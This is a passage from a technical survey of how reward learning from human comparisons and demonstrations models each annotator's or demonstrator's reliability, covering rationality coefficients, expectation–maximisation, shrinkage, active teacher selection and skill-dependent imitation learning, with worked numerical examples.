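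The gain on faces may be tiny partly because the people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated bad workers, who clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. When these made up as much as 44% of the workforce, the Bradley–Terry ranking became much worse, while BoRaEM and similar methods held up best. So annotator coefficients seem most useful as a safeguard when quality control has failed or never took place.

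### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an expert

TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), a method by Hosseini and colleagues, uses the same choice model with a neural network reward. A simulated robot trains on the learned reward while experts keep comparing its behaviours. An early mistake about the reward therefore changes which behaviours the experts see next and can be hard to undo.

TTP fixes the scale by dividing every coefficient by the largest one in absolute value. The starting point fixes the sign. The reward starts at zero everywhere and all experts start with the same coefficient, so the first update is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit that weights all experts equally, and the majority determines the reward's sign. Experts who agree with that reward then gain influence, while the coefficients of those who consistently disagree become negative.

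Hosseini and colleagues first tested this with four simulated experts and no robot. With three reliable experts and one inverted expert, TTP found the right sign in all 200 runs. When the reward started from large random values instead, TTP found the right sign in only 36% of runs, because the arbitrary starting reward determined which experts it treated as reliable. With one reliable expert and three inverted ones, TTP got the sign wrong every time. In a larger test with ten experts, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered inverted ones, and about half the time when there were equally many.

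They also trained simulated robots. On a manipulation task with one inverted expert in four, the robot trained with TTP eventually succeeded about 85% of the time, against 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the system that TTP extends, gives every expert equal weight and almost never succeeded. When the fourth expert answered at random instead, PEBBLE also learned the task, and the gap between the two systems was smaller.

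An inverted expert can be more useful than a random one, as the $\beta_j^2$ rule predicts. On a walking task with 500 comparisons and five experts, two reliable and three random, replacing one random expert with an inverted one raised the robot's score from 263 to 533. The evidence is limited, since each setting had five runs and one of the four such replacements did not help.

TTP also includes a weight that reduces the influence of experts with small coefficients even more. The likelihood doesn't require this weight, but in one test the robot's score levelled off near 550 without it and reached about 950 with it. The likelihood alone may therefore discount unreliable experts too slowly while the reward is still changing.

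The inverted experts in these simulations were exact mirror images of the reliable ones. An expert who was inverted only some of the time got a coefficient near zero or slightly positive, so TTP mostly ignored them.

### Errors that do not depend on the gap

An older family of models omits the reward gap. Dawid and Skene (1979) gave each observer a *confusion matrix*, which lists the probability of reporting each label for each possible true label. They estimated these matrices by expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the true labels from everybody's answers and re-estimating each observer's error rates from how well their answers match those estimates.

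Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this to comparisons in which annotators can prefer either answer or label the pair a tie. Their method, RGPO, then trains a language model on the inferred preferences and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. A pair on which they are evenly split still gets a weight of one half. Hosseini and colleagues describe RE-PO as also using an expectation–maximisation procedure to estimate how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, and weighting the training data accordingly.

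These models differ most from the Boltzmann model on obvious pairs. Someone with $\beta_j=1$ makes a mistake 27% of the time when the gap is 1, but 0.7% of the time when it is 5. Someone with a constant error rate of 27% is wrong equally often at both gaps. The Boltzmann model suits people who make mistakes mainly when the options are close, and a constant rate suits people who sometimes answer without reading. In a test that combined TTP's reward network with a constant error rate for each expert, the robot learned more slowly and finished with a lower score. But the simulated experts' choices depended on the gap, so that test favoured the Boltzmann model.

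RGPO does not measure how close the two options in a pair are, so an annotator who happens to get mostly close pairs can look less reliable than an equally careful colleague who gets obvious ones. This casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' claim that their reliability scores do not unfairly penalise annotators who judged many ambiguous pairs.

Expectation–maximisation also needs several labels for each item, since with a single label there is no other opinion to check it against. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating reliability while they fine-tune a language model, whose predictions serve as the second opinion. REALM handles questions with a fixed set of $K$ possible answers, and it models annotator $j$'s answer as

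$$P_j(y)=b_j\,p(y)+\frac{1-b_j}{K}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the language model's probability for answer $y$, and $b_j$ is the share of answers that follow $p$ rather than a uniform guess. Ghiasvand and colleagues write $b_j$ as $\beta$, but because it is a share, it isn't a rationality coefficient.

A mid-sized model trained with REALM reached 92.4% accuracy at classifying Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not, using one crowd worker's label per comment. The same model reached 84.7% when trained without regard to who gave each label. When each comment kept all its labels, REALM reached 93.5% and training on Dawid–Skene labels reached 91.6%. The training data came only from the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least, so the workers' quality varied more than a normal workforce's would. REALM made almost no difference on a set of Reddit comments labelled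 by trained raters of similar quality.

REALM recovered reliabilities poorly when there were only two possible answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. One annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. The learned $b_j$ for the good annotator was only 0.28. With $K=2$, the formula becomes

$$P_j(y)=\tfrac12+b_j\big(p(y)-\tfrac12\big).$$

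Halving $b_j$ and doubling the distance of $p(y)$ from one half leaves the prediction unchanged, as long as $p(y)$ stays between 0 and 1. Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the poor estimate to how similar the two parts of the mixture are when there are only two options.

That can only be part of the explanation, because $b_j$ must be at least 0.8 for someone to be right 90% of the time. Someone who is right 10% of the time on two-option questions is inverted, meaning they usually choose the opposite of the correct answer, and $b_j$ cannot represent this because it cannot be negative. The likelihood would be higher if the language model learned the wrong answers and trusted the two inverted annotators. This is the sign problem again, with the majority usually wrong. The language model's existing knowledge of physics probably kept it from learning the wrong answers, but only narrowly. When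 REALM updated the reliabilities more slowly, accuracy fell to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. Every comparison without a tie option is a two-option question, so anyone who adapts REALM to comparisons will face the same problem.

### When each person gives few answers

The face data contain about 61 judgements per worker, and the reading data about 19. A coefficient estimated from so few answers can be far off. The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls each person's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly for people who have given fewer answers.

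Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to people who rate answers from 0 to 100. For each person, Raj fits a slope and an offset that convert a reward model's output into that person's scores. The shrunken slope is

$$\hat\alpha_j=\omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j^{\text{own}}+(1-\omega_j)\,\alpha_{\text{pop}},\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across people, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the person's estimate and the average. The method is called *empirical Bayes* because it estimates $\tau^2$ from the same data instead of fixing it beforehand. The same method is used for the offsets.

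Raj tested PEBS on PRISM, a data set of conversations that people in 75 countries had with language models. For 1,394 participants, shrinkage reduced the error in predicted scores by 8.58% compared with using one slope and offset for everyone. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%. Shrinkage began to help once a person had given five ratings, while separate fits needed about twenty. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the common slope and offset. Even with all the data, predictions became worse for 28% of people.

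Most of that improvement would disappear if the feedback were comparisons. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and adding slopes gained only about another percentage point. When one person compares two answers, their offset cancels, leaving only the slope, which plays the role of $\beta_j$. PEBS leaves the reward model unchanged, so it cannot improve the ranking of two answers for anyone with a positive slope. The reward model ordered 68.34% of pairs correctly before and after applying PEBS.

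Inverted annotators, who reliably prefer worse answers, seem rare among people who rate their own conversations. After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope, and it was close to zero. Inverted annotators may still turn up among careless crowd workers.

### Which annotator to ask

A researcher who knows the coefficients can use them to decide who should answer the next question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues studied this case in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), choosing the teacher whose answer had the highest expected value of information. They found that asking a less rational teacher was often better.

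Suppose, for example, that one annotator has $\beta_j=1$ and another has $\beta_j=3$, and we want to choose between two equally likely hypotheses about outputs A and B. The table gives the expected information from one answer, in bits.

| What we want to know | $\beta_j=1$ | $\beta_j=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Is A better by 1 or worse by 1? | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Is A better by 1 or better by 3? | 0.07 | 0.02 |

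The more reliable annotator is much better at revealing which output is preferable. But that annotator would choose A 95% of the time if the gap were 1 and almost always if it were 3, so one more vote for A provides little information about the size of the gap. The noisier annotator would choose A 73% of the time if the gap were 1 and 95% if it were 3, so their votes provide more information about its size.

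This advantage depends on which pairs are available. With one unknown feature weight $\theta$, the information in a comparison depends on the annotator only through $x=\beta_j\theta\Delta\phi$:

$$\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)(\Delta\phi)^2=\frac{x^2\,\sigma(x)\,[1-\sigma(x)]}{\theta^2}.$$

Every annotator with a nonzero coefficient therefore reaches the same maximum on a pair with the right gap, which is wider for noisier annotators. If only close pairs are available, the $\beta_j^2$ rule applies, and an annotator with half the coefficient is worth asking only if their answer costs less than a quarter as much. A noisier annotator is worth asking at the same price when the remaining pairs are too obvious for the reliable one and the size of the gap matters, for instance because the reward must trade off one quality against another.

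All of this assumes that the researcher already knows the coefficients. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) let the learner infer teachers' characteristics as well. Some questions then need to go to more than one teacher, because sending each question only to whoever seems best removes the shared judgements that identify the coefficients.

### When a low coefficient marks a minority

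The model in this section lets annotators differ in reliability but assumes they all want the same thing. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence against that assumption. It sorts the reasons annotators disagree into ten categories and finds that most disagreements arose from underspecified tasks or different tastes in response style, not from mistakes. If a user asks for a poem without specifying a length, two careful annotators may well disagree every time.

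Suppose that a hundred annotators judge equal numbers of answer pairs that differ only in accuracy and pairs that differ only in length. All of them choose the more accurate answer 73% of the time. On length, seventy choose the shorter answer and thirty the longer one, also 73% of the time. Relative to their own values, everyone has a coefficient of 1. The best fit with a shared reward matches the majority's values and gives the other thirty a coefficient of 0. By the majority's standard, these thirty are right on 73% of accuracy pairs and 27% of length pairs, which averages 50%, so they look like people who click at random. The fit therefore gives no weight to their judgements about length or about accuracy, even though everyone agrees on accuracy.

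The experiments with BoRaEM, TTP and REALM could not reveal this failure because each had a right answer, such as a person's age, a passage's reading level or a simulated reward. They show that coefficients can find unreliable people when a right answer exists, but not that a low coefficient means carelessness when people judge tone, length or politics.

On PRISM, where people do judge such things, Raj finds that slopes differ between people far more than rating noise can explain (a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6). Raj attributes most of this variation to differences in values, but someone who habitually uses the whole scale would also have a stable, unusual slope, so the ratio doesn't show why people differ. Because shrinkage pulls people with few ratings towards the majority, Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter to a decision.

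If annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the table of log-odds can show whether they differ in more than their coefficients. In the example, the majority's log-odds on accuracy and brevity are (1, 1) and the minority's are (1, −1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the table has rank two. A few dozen answers per person are too few to check individuals this way, but the check may work on groups of people with similar answers. Until someone has run it, a low coefficient is a better reason to examine a person's choices than to discard their answers.

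If the check fails, a natural repair is to give each group $g$ its own reward function and keep personal coefficients within the group:

$$P_j(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r_g(a)-r_g(b)]\big).$$

Learning a temperature for each group can also show whether one group is noisier than another, but only if the groups' rewards are on a common scale. The scale of each group's reward is arbitrary, so relating them requires something more, such as an assumption that both groups care equally about accuracy. In the example, that assumption correctly gives both groups a coefficient of 1.

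Sorting people into groups by background is unlikely to work well. Raj compared PRISM participants' slopes and offsets with their age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only the association between gender and offset survived correction for multiple testing, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Researchers would have to infer the groups from people's choices, which requires still more answers from each person.

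## Should the coefficient vary with the difficulty or the situation?

Giving each annotator their own coefficient still models them as equally reliable on every question. But an annotator may see at a glance which of two answers is better organised, yet need half an hour to find out which one gives the wrong drug dose. The coefficient has to vary between comparisons to represent this difference.

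A choice can be difficult because the options are almost equally good. The Boltzmann model already covers this case, since errors become more common as the reward gap shrinks. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models this kind of difficulty by deriving the share of correct labels from $\beta$ and the reward gaps together. It also suggests a way to reduce these errors by comparing answers to different questions, because their rewards differ more on average than those of two answers to the same question.

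A choice can also be difficult when one option is much better but the difference is hard to see. Comparing answers to different questions might make the difference even harder to see, since the annotator may have to compare a recipe with a proof. A constant coefficient cannot represent difficulty that varies while the reward gap stays the same.

### A visible difference and one that takes checking

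Suppose that answers differ only in clarity and factual accuracy, and that one unit of each is worth a reward of 1. Consider two pairs of answers, each with a reward gap of 1. In the first pair, the better answer is visibly clearer, and annotators have $\beta=3$ and choose it 95% of the time. In the second pair, the better answer avoids a factual error that takes checking to find, and annotators have $\beta=0.3$ and choose it 57% of the time.

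The log-odds of these choices are 3 and 0.3. A learner with a constant coefficient divides both by the same number, so it infers that accuracy matters a tenth as much as clarity. More data from the same annotators only makes the learner more certain of this.

The mistake is easy to miss because the learned reward ranks both pairs correctly, but it shows up when an answer is better in one respect and worse in another. An answer that is 0.2 units clearer than its rival but contains one more factual error has a true reward 0.8 lower. A learner that assumes $\beta=1$ rates it 0.3 higher, since $3\times0.2-0.3=0.3$. A language model trained on this reward would learn to make its answers clearer at the expense of checking them for errors.

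In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) describe a similar pattern in practice. Reward models often give more weight to an answer's length, or to its agreement with the user, than to its correctness. Singhal and colleagues see unreliable annotators as a major cause.

With the right coefficients, the learner would divide 3 by 3 and 0.3 by 0.3 and recover equal weights. It would still have little information about accuracy. Information depends so strongly on $\beta$ that about 18 accuracy comparisons provide as much as one clarity comparison.

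But the same choices could come from people who judge both qualities equally well and care a tenth as much about accuracy. A later section proves the general form of this confounding problem. Any model with a varying coefficient therefore needs an anchor, meaning an assumption or outside information that prevents differences in reward from being attributed to the coefficient.

Disagreement between annotators cannot serve as the anchor, because annotators disagree both when two responses are close in quality and when the difference is hard to notice. For example, the method of Huang and colleagues drops pairs that it infers to be ties. If annotators call a pair a tie because they missed a factual error, dropping that pair makes accuracy count for even less in the learned reward.

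Demonstrations might help. If demonstrators know the facts and their answers imply equal weights, the proportionality check would fail, because the weights from demonstrations, (1, 1), are not proportional to those from comparisons, (3, 0.3). A developer would still have to decide which source to trust about accuracy.

### Coefficients that depend on the annotator's background

One anchor is to let the coefficient depend only on things that don't affect the reward. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the annotator's background. Let $x$ be an annotator's profile and $z$ the difference between the features of two answers. The probability of choosing the first answer is

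$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta(x)\,\theta\cdot z\big),\qquad \beta(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma\cdot\psi(x),$$

where $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known functions of the profile, and the fit has to find $\theta$ and $\gamma$.

The loss is convex in $\theta$ when $\gamma$ is fixed, and in $\gamma$ when $\theta$ is fixed, but not always in both together. Liu and colleagues therefore use *alternating gradient descent*, which takes a small step to improve $\theta$, then a small step to improve $\gamma$, and repeats. They prove that after $T$ rounds on $n$ comparisons, the squared error is at most

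$$\rho^T b^2+\frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)\,n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta-1/n$, for large enough $n$. Here $b$ bounds the error of the starting point, $\rho$ is less than 1 and $C$ is a constant. The first term shrinks as the algorithm runs, and the second shrinks as data accumulate. The proof requires a starting point already close to the truth, and only weak interaction between the estimates of $\theta$ and $\gamma$.

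In their simulations, the true coefficient was negative for half the annotators. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time with 200, 400 or 600 comparisons.

The known term $\psi_0$ sets the scale, which would otherwise be arbitrary. The coefficient and the reward can then be separated because the coefficient depends on the annotator and the reward depends on the answers. A table of log-odds with a row for each annotator profile and a column for each pair of answers has rank one, as it does when each annotator has a personal coefficient.

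Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons they constructed from PRISM scores. Relative to a baseline group, the coefficient was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. It was 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluency in English raised it by only 0.009.

These results are weak evidence about rationality, for several reasons. The fit uses the first variable in the profile as $\psi_0$, which assumes that this variable's effect is exactly 1. The confidence intervals, which extend only about 0.005 either side of many estimates, are probably too narrow because they treat comparisons as independent, although each participant supplied about 28 on average. Raj found no reliable link between slopes and age or fluency in the same data set. A group can also get a high coefficient because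 its tastes dominate the shared reward.

The paper's main text also doesn't test whether the varying coefficient predicts people's choices on PRISM better than a constant one. It does test the confidence intervals, by choosing among candidate answers according to the lower end of each answer's interval instead of its estimated reward. A separate reward model scored the answers chosen this way higher in 17 of 20 settings, but a constant coefficient could also produce that result.

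*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) has a similar anchor. It ranks language models from judges' comparisons of their answers. Judge $k$'s coefficient is $\exp(a_k+b_k\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the standardised logarithm of the question's length and the exponential keeps the coefficient positive. A theorem gives conditions under which the model is identifiable up to the zero point and scale of the scores.

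This works because each language model has the same score for questions of every length. If a strong model's advantage actually grows on long questions, the fit will make the judges look more discerning on those questions than they are.

Neither approach can solve the problem in the example of clarity and accuracy, because both the reward and the coefficient there depend on whether the answers differ in accuracy. Suppose we add an indicator for factual pairs to the inputs of $\beta$, so that the coefficient is $1+\gamma$ on factual pairs and 1 on others. The log-odds on a factual pair are then $(1+\gamma)\theta_{\text{acc}}$, and the data determine only that product.

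### Coefficients that depend on the state

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, applies the idea to demonstrations. If $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$, the probability that person $i$ takes path $\xi$ is

$$P_i(\xi)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{s\in\xi}\beta_i(s)\,r(s)\Big),\qquad r(s)=\theta\cdot\phi(s),\quad \beta_i(s)=w_i\cdot\phi(s).$$

Lerner uses costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign. Everyone shares the reward weights $\theta$, and each person has their own $w_i$. The fitting procedure searches for the values of $\theta$ and all the $w_i$ that are jointly most probable given the demonstrations.

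The reward can be distinguished from the coefficient because people share the same reward. Lerner points out that with one person the parameters are redundant, because nothing identifies one set as the reward and the other as the coefficient. Swapping $w$ and $\theta$ leaves every probability unchanged.

Whether several people are enough depends on the features. With two features, the product in the exponent is

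$$\beta_i(s)\,r(s)=(w_{i1}\phi_1+w_{i2}\phi_2)(\theta_1\phi_1+\theta_2\phi_2).$$

If states contain both features in varying amounts, this polynomial factors in only one way, apart from the order and scale of the factors. We can then recover both factors from sufficiently varied behaviour, and the one that different people share is the reward. But if each state has only one of the features, as on a board of coloured tiles, the cross terms vanish and only the products $w_{i1}\theta_1$ and $w_{i2}\theta_2$ remain. We can then double $\theta_2$ and halve everybody's $w_{i2}$ without changing any behaviour, so even with more people we cannot distinguish a feature that everyone handles badly from one that nobody cares about much.

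The formula is also an odd model of irrationality, because $\beta_i(s)$ multiplies the reward of each state the person passes through. A low value on icy tiles therefore describes someone who hardly minds being on ice, not someone who tries to avoid it and slips. A model of slipping should apply the coefficient to the value of each possible move, which would make it similar to models of demonstrators' skill.

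Lerner offers little evidence that the method works. In one simulated grid world, it recovered $\theta=(0,1)$ and $w=(1,100)$ from a discrete set of candidate values. Lerner also planned to test it on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but did not do so.

### The expertise problem

People also specialise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, cite an earlier project that trained some annotators to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others to judge summaries of CNN articles. They give teacher $j$ a coefficient that depends on both of the behaviours in a comparison:

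$$\beta_j(\xi_1,\xi_2)=\exp\Big(-\big\|b\big([g(\xi_1),g(\xi_2)]-c_j\big)\big\|^2\Big).$$

The function $g$ summarises a behaviour in a few numbers, $c_j$ is the centre of the teacher's specialism, and $b$ controls how narrow that specialism is. The coefficient is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The *expertise problem* is to decide which comparisons to request, and from whom, when the learner does not know these functions.

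Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers with different areas of expertise and trained PEBBLE on two control tasks. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final score over five runs.

| Who answers | Which pairs | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher | Reward networks disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest $\beta_j$ | Reward networks disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
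| Highest $\beta_j$ | Similar behaviours | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest $\beta_j$ | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the right specialist clearly helped with walking. The results for the pole vary so much between runs that they say less.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried pairing similar behaviours because every teacher gets a low coefficient when the two behaviours belong to different specialisms. Similar pairs avoid this but also tend to have a smaller gap between their rewards. The choice model multiplies $\beta$ by that gap, so a higher $\beta$ may gain nothing if the gap shrinks. This could be why the pole-balancing score was lower with similar pairs, although five runs are too few to be sure.

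This experiment has no anchor because it didn't need to estimate $\beta_j$. The program that chose the teacher used the true values, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. The scores show how much a learner could gain from knowing who is expert in what. Daniels-Koch and Freedman suggest inferring expertise from how much a teacher's answers vary across similar questions. This would catch guessing, but a teacher with a firm misconception would look like an expert.

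### Reliability estimates from outside the preference data

In the clarity and accuracy example, a developer may know that people are bad at spotting factual errors. *Reliability-aware preference learning*, by Singhal and colleagues, uses such knowledge to adjust the Bradley–Terry model according to how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes this line of work as setting $\beta$ according to difficulty, estimated from evidence such as clicks, time spent or a model's predictions.

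Singhal and colleagues tested their adjustment in a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable. The resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods. The example would lead us to expect a change in this direction, because dividing by a smaller coefficient enlarges the inferred gap. But when only some comparisons get the low coefficient, underestimating it is no safer than overestimating it. If the estimated coefficient for factual pairs were 0.1 instead of 0.3, accuracy would seem three times as important as clarity.

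Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model whether each individual choice looks biased. In the Linda problem, one of their examples, people read about a politically active woman and then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If an annotator makes this choice, the language model should assign a high probability $D$ that bias influenced it. The coefficient is then

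$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(t-D)\big),$$

where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ controls how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. With the values Horter and colleagues chose for their larger data set, $k=30$ and $t=0.4$, the coefficient is 0.95 at $D=0.3$ and 0.05 at $D=0.5$.

They tested this on questions written to provoke cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and a biased one. They generated the labels without annotators, with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a language model.

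On 2,900 held-out questions from CogBias, the larger data set, the fine-tuned model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and about 1.7% for models trained with a constant $\beta$. On BRU, the smaller data set, the fine-tuned model scored 49.2% and the constant-$\beta$ models scored 9% to 10%, but the test had only 21 questions.

The failure of constant coefficients was inevitable. Let $\Delta$ be the inferred reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one, and let $\beta_R$ and $\beta_B$ be the coefficients on labels that favour each. The loss for one question is

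$$-\log\sigma(\beta_R\Delta)-3\log\sigma(-\beta_B\Delta).$$

The loss is convex, with slope $(3\beta_B-\beta_R)/2$ at $\Delta=0$, so the fitted reward is higher for the correct answer only if $\beta_R>3\beta_B$. No positive constant satisfies this condition, because a constant makes $\beta_R$ and $\beta_B$ equal. The formula for $\beta$ satisfies it easily when the language model's scores are right, since 0.95 is about twenty times 0.05.

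A true rationality coefficient could not satisfy it either. In the Boltzmann model, $\beta$ describes the person facing the question, so it is the same whichever answer they choose. Horter and colleagues' ablation on BRU illustrates this. Accuracy was 9.9% with $\beta=1$, 9.4% when $\beta$ depended only on how bias-prone the scenario was, and 54.6% when it depended only on the chosen response.

Once $\beta$ depends on the answer, the formula no longer gives choice probabilities. For example, if the correct answer is worth 1 more than the other, with $\beta_R=0.95$ and $\beta_B=0.05$, the two "probabilities" are 0.72 and 0.49, which add up to 1.21. It is better to read $\beta$ as a weight on each label, so the language model's output in effect determines how much each label counts. Horter and colleagues do not report a comparison with the obvious alternative of training on the language model's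 own verdicts and ignoring the simulated annotators.

Their ablation therefore shows only that question-level coefficients fail when most labels are wrong. In the clarity and accuracy example, 57% of annotators choose correctly, and a lower coefficient for factual pairs is enough to correct the trade-off.

### When the outside judge is wrong

An outside judge also makes errors, and in the experiments of Horter and colleagues, the method's gains closely tracked the judge's accuracy. On CogBias, the language model judge identified the biased response 82.2% of the time. The method gained more than 80 percentage points over a constant coefficient on the 21 types of bias where the judge's accuracy was above 85%, but at most one point on the four types where it was below 55%.

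The language model judge also needed a small set of questions with known answers, so the anchor included both. Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each type of bias to find the types on which the judge's scores were consistently backwards, and reversed the scores for those types. They chose $k$ and $t$ by how well the results separated correct from biased preferences on validation data.

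They conclude that the method tolerates a noisy judge. They added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, and measured the ratio of the average $\beta_R-\beta_B$ when the judge was right to the average $\beta_B-\beta_R$ when it was wrong. The ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12 but stayed above 1. This is a weak test, because they did not retrain any models on the noisy scores and a ratio above 1 does not ensure that $\beta_R>3\beta_B$. The results for the four types of bias where the judge was near random are better evidence, and there the method achieved almost nothing. It also did no harm, but constant coefficients were already at about 2%, so there was little room to do worse.

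Random errors in an estimated coefficient do not cancel out. Suppose the true coefficient for a set of factual pairs is 0.3, but a judge rating their difficulty assigns 0.15 to half of them and 0.6 to the other half, so it is off by a factor of two in each direction. The fit then puts the reward gap at about 0.59 instead of 1, because pairs with a higher assumed coefficient have more influence. That is still much closer than the 0.1 that a constant coefficient gives. Consistent errors are worse in one respect, since they can exaggerate the importance of accuracy as well as understate it, and the comparisons cannot correct them.

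Methods that estimate reliability from the labels alone, such as *RE-PO* (2025), rely on agreement. If three quarters of the labels favour a biased answer, these methods will tend to treat the correct quarter as mistakes.

Even if a judge predicted people's error rates perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the errors depend on the reward gap. Suppose an annotator checks the facts in 16% of pairs and guesses on the rest. If they are right 95% of the time after checking at a reward gap of 1, they choose the better answer 57% of the time overall, the same as someone with $\beta=0.3$. At a gap of 5, the person with $\beta=0.3$ is right 82% of the time, but the occasional checker is right only 58% of the time because they still guess on the pairs they don't check.

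For such people, it makes more sense to model a chance that the label is reversed, as Xu, Ye and colleagues do in *When Human Preferences Flip*, where that chance varies from pair to pair. Assuming the wrong pattern of noise can impair learning. In simulated control tasks, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* found that a leading noise-robust method learned significantly worse in some settings where the noise depended on features of the behaviour.

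Horter and colleagues also raise the risk of paternalism, since their method lets a language model overrule what people explicitly chose. They defend it as limited to situations where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. Overruling the simulated annotators was easy to justify because the test questions had correct answers. It would be much harder for questions of tone or politics, where the judge's idea of bias may just be another opinion. A judge that rates a question's difficulty without seeing the annotator's answer has less power. If its coefficient is positive and the same for both answers, it can change how much the majority's choice counts on that pair, but it cannot turn those votes into evidence for the other answer.

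## How can the skill of demonstrators be modelled?

A demonstrator has to get a whole series of decisions right, rather than the single decision needed to compare two finished attempts. A person who picks the right move 99% of the time gets through a hundred moves without a mistake only 37% of the time. Each mistake also changes the situation the demonstrator faces next. A single slip can leave a robot arm in a position that the person has never had to recover from, so a poor demonstration may consist of one real error and dozens of moves spent dealing with it.

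A machine that copies demonstrations by fitting each decision separately also makes compounding errors, because it drifts into situations that the data do not cover, as Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*.

A demonstrator may also lack one particular skill, fail to plan far enough ahead, or be new to the task. A single $\beta_D$ treats all of these as the same random noise.

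### Skill that varies by person and state

ILEED, the method that Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) present in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, learns a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It assumes that there is one best policy $\pi^*$ and that demonstrator $i$ follows it only part of the time:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|},\qquad \rho_i(s)=\sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big).$$

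Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions, $f(s)$ lists how much state $s$ requires each of several skills, and $\omega_i$ lists how good demonstrator $i$ is at them. The formula has the same form as REALM's model of annotators, except that the share of good actions depends on the state. When actions are continuous, such as the speed of a joint, lower skill widens the spread of actions instead. ILEED fits $\pi^*$, $f$ and every $\omega_i$ together by maximum likelihood. The data must identify who gave each demonstration, but not how skilled they are.

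Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states and three actions. In state 1, demonstrator 1 chooses the actions with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and demonstrator 2 with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). ILEED can recover demonstrator 1's probabilities as the best policy in that state and give demonstrator 2 a skill of 0.14 there, whereas ordinary copying averages the two demonstrators' probabilities.

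State 1 alone does not identify the best policy, which could also be to take the first action every time, with skills of 0.7 and 0.1. State 2 rules this out. It requires both skills, and demonstrator 1 never takes the first action there, but would take it 24% of the time with the lower skill from state 1. Beliaev and colleagues prove that such links between states can make the best policy identifiable if we already know $f$. In practice, ILEED has to learn $f$ too.

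"Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" reports that its method, ILEED, outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, but this count includes 8 ties, so ILEED was strictly better in 13. Sixteen of the settings used small grid worlds with simulated demonstrators, whose behaviour was generated by the same formula ILEED uses to model them. In a world with moving obstacles, where one demonstrator in ten was competent, ILEED scored 0.91 and ordinary copying scored 0.18.

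Some of the gains probably have little to do with telling demonstrators apart. In the same world, ILEED scored 0.94 and ordinary copying 0.63 when all ten demonstrators were 99% reliable. Random actions can't have caused much of that gap, since the policy that generated the data still scored 0.94 when it acted at random 10% of the time. Allowing for noise may have made the fit less sensitive to odd actions.

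The other seven settings used recordings of six people steering a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. ILEED's average success rate was 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for the strongest copying method. The gain was about 7 to 8 points on data from two people of similar skill, 3 to 4 points on data from two such pairs, and zero on data from all six people. If the gains came from recognising the better operators, we would expect them to be largest on the mixed data. But the mixed data sets were also larger, which may have left less room for improvement.

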